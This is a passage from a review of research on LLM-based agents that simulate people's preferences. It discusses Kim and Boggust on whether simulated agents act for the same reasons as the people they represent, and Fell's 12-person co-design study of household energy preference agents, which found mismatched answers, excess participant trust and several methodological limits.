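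Even a coherent agent may act for different reasons than the person it simulates. Kim and Boggust (2026), in *What People Almost Did*, give the example of two teenagers who don't post on social media. One wrote a post and deleted it for fear of being judged, while the other never thought of posting. A simulation that predicts that neither will post is correct, but better privacy settings would help only the first. The same problem arises with preference falsification, as when a junior employee endorses the boss's plan out of fear for their career and a senior one endorses it because they are convinced.

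Kim and Boggust therefore propose comparing the agent's stated reasons with those of the people it represents. This is harder than comparing actions, because models' explanations often omit what influenced their behavior, and people don't fully know their own motives. The comparison would at least expose a simulation that produces the right amount of silence but from the wrong people or for the wrong reasons.

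### Preference agents that people helped to design

People could check such reasons themselves if they helped build the agents that represent them. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tried this with 12 people in the UK, using questions about household energy. Each participant filled in a survey, and GPT-5 used the answers to write a description of their values, personality and home. In an interview, participants corrected the description and compared their answers to three scenarios with the agent's. If the answers clearly differed, Fell updated the description and tried again. Later, participants and agents separately answered questions about new scenarios.

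Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, but on the new scenarios, agreement between agents and their owners ranged from close to almost none. Participants sometimes chose a neutral answer, but the agents never did, and the agents gave strong answers more often. Some agents supported slowing the charging of electric cars when renewable generation was low while their owners opposed it, but no agent opposed it when its owner supported it. The owners worried about needing the car in an emergency, while the agents mostly wrote about benefits to the grid.

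Pohl and colleagues' models chose neutral answers too often, which seems to contradict this, but they were predicting another person's rating, whereas Fell's agents had to take a position as the person they simulated. Fell's agents also clustered around the middle on questions with numerical answers. In both cases, the simulated people differed from each other less than the real ones did.

Fell suggests that taking part may work as an "overtrust engine". Participants saw few tests, and those that went badly usually led to corrections. They may have recognised themselves in general statements, as readers of horoscopes do, or liked the agent more because they had helped to make it. Some also moved closer to the agent's views. One participant had opposed automatic control of appliances, but decided after reading the agent's answer that they really objected to control by somebody else.

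That change could mean that the agent had attributed views to the participant that they didn't hold, or that it had helped them work out what they thought. Few people have settled views on energy tariffs, so their answers might differ from week to week even without an agent. Asking the participants the same questions twice would show how much agreement to expect.

The experiment also had no group that received a finished agent without helping to design it, so it can't show that participation caused the excess trust. Twelve people and one model are too few to estimate how common excess trust is. A larger trial could randomly assign people to design an agent or receive a finished one, show them how it answers new questions, and compare their trust in it before and after.
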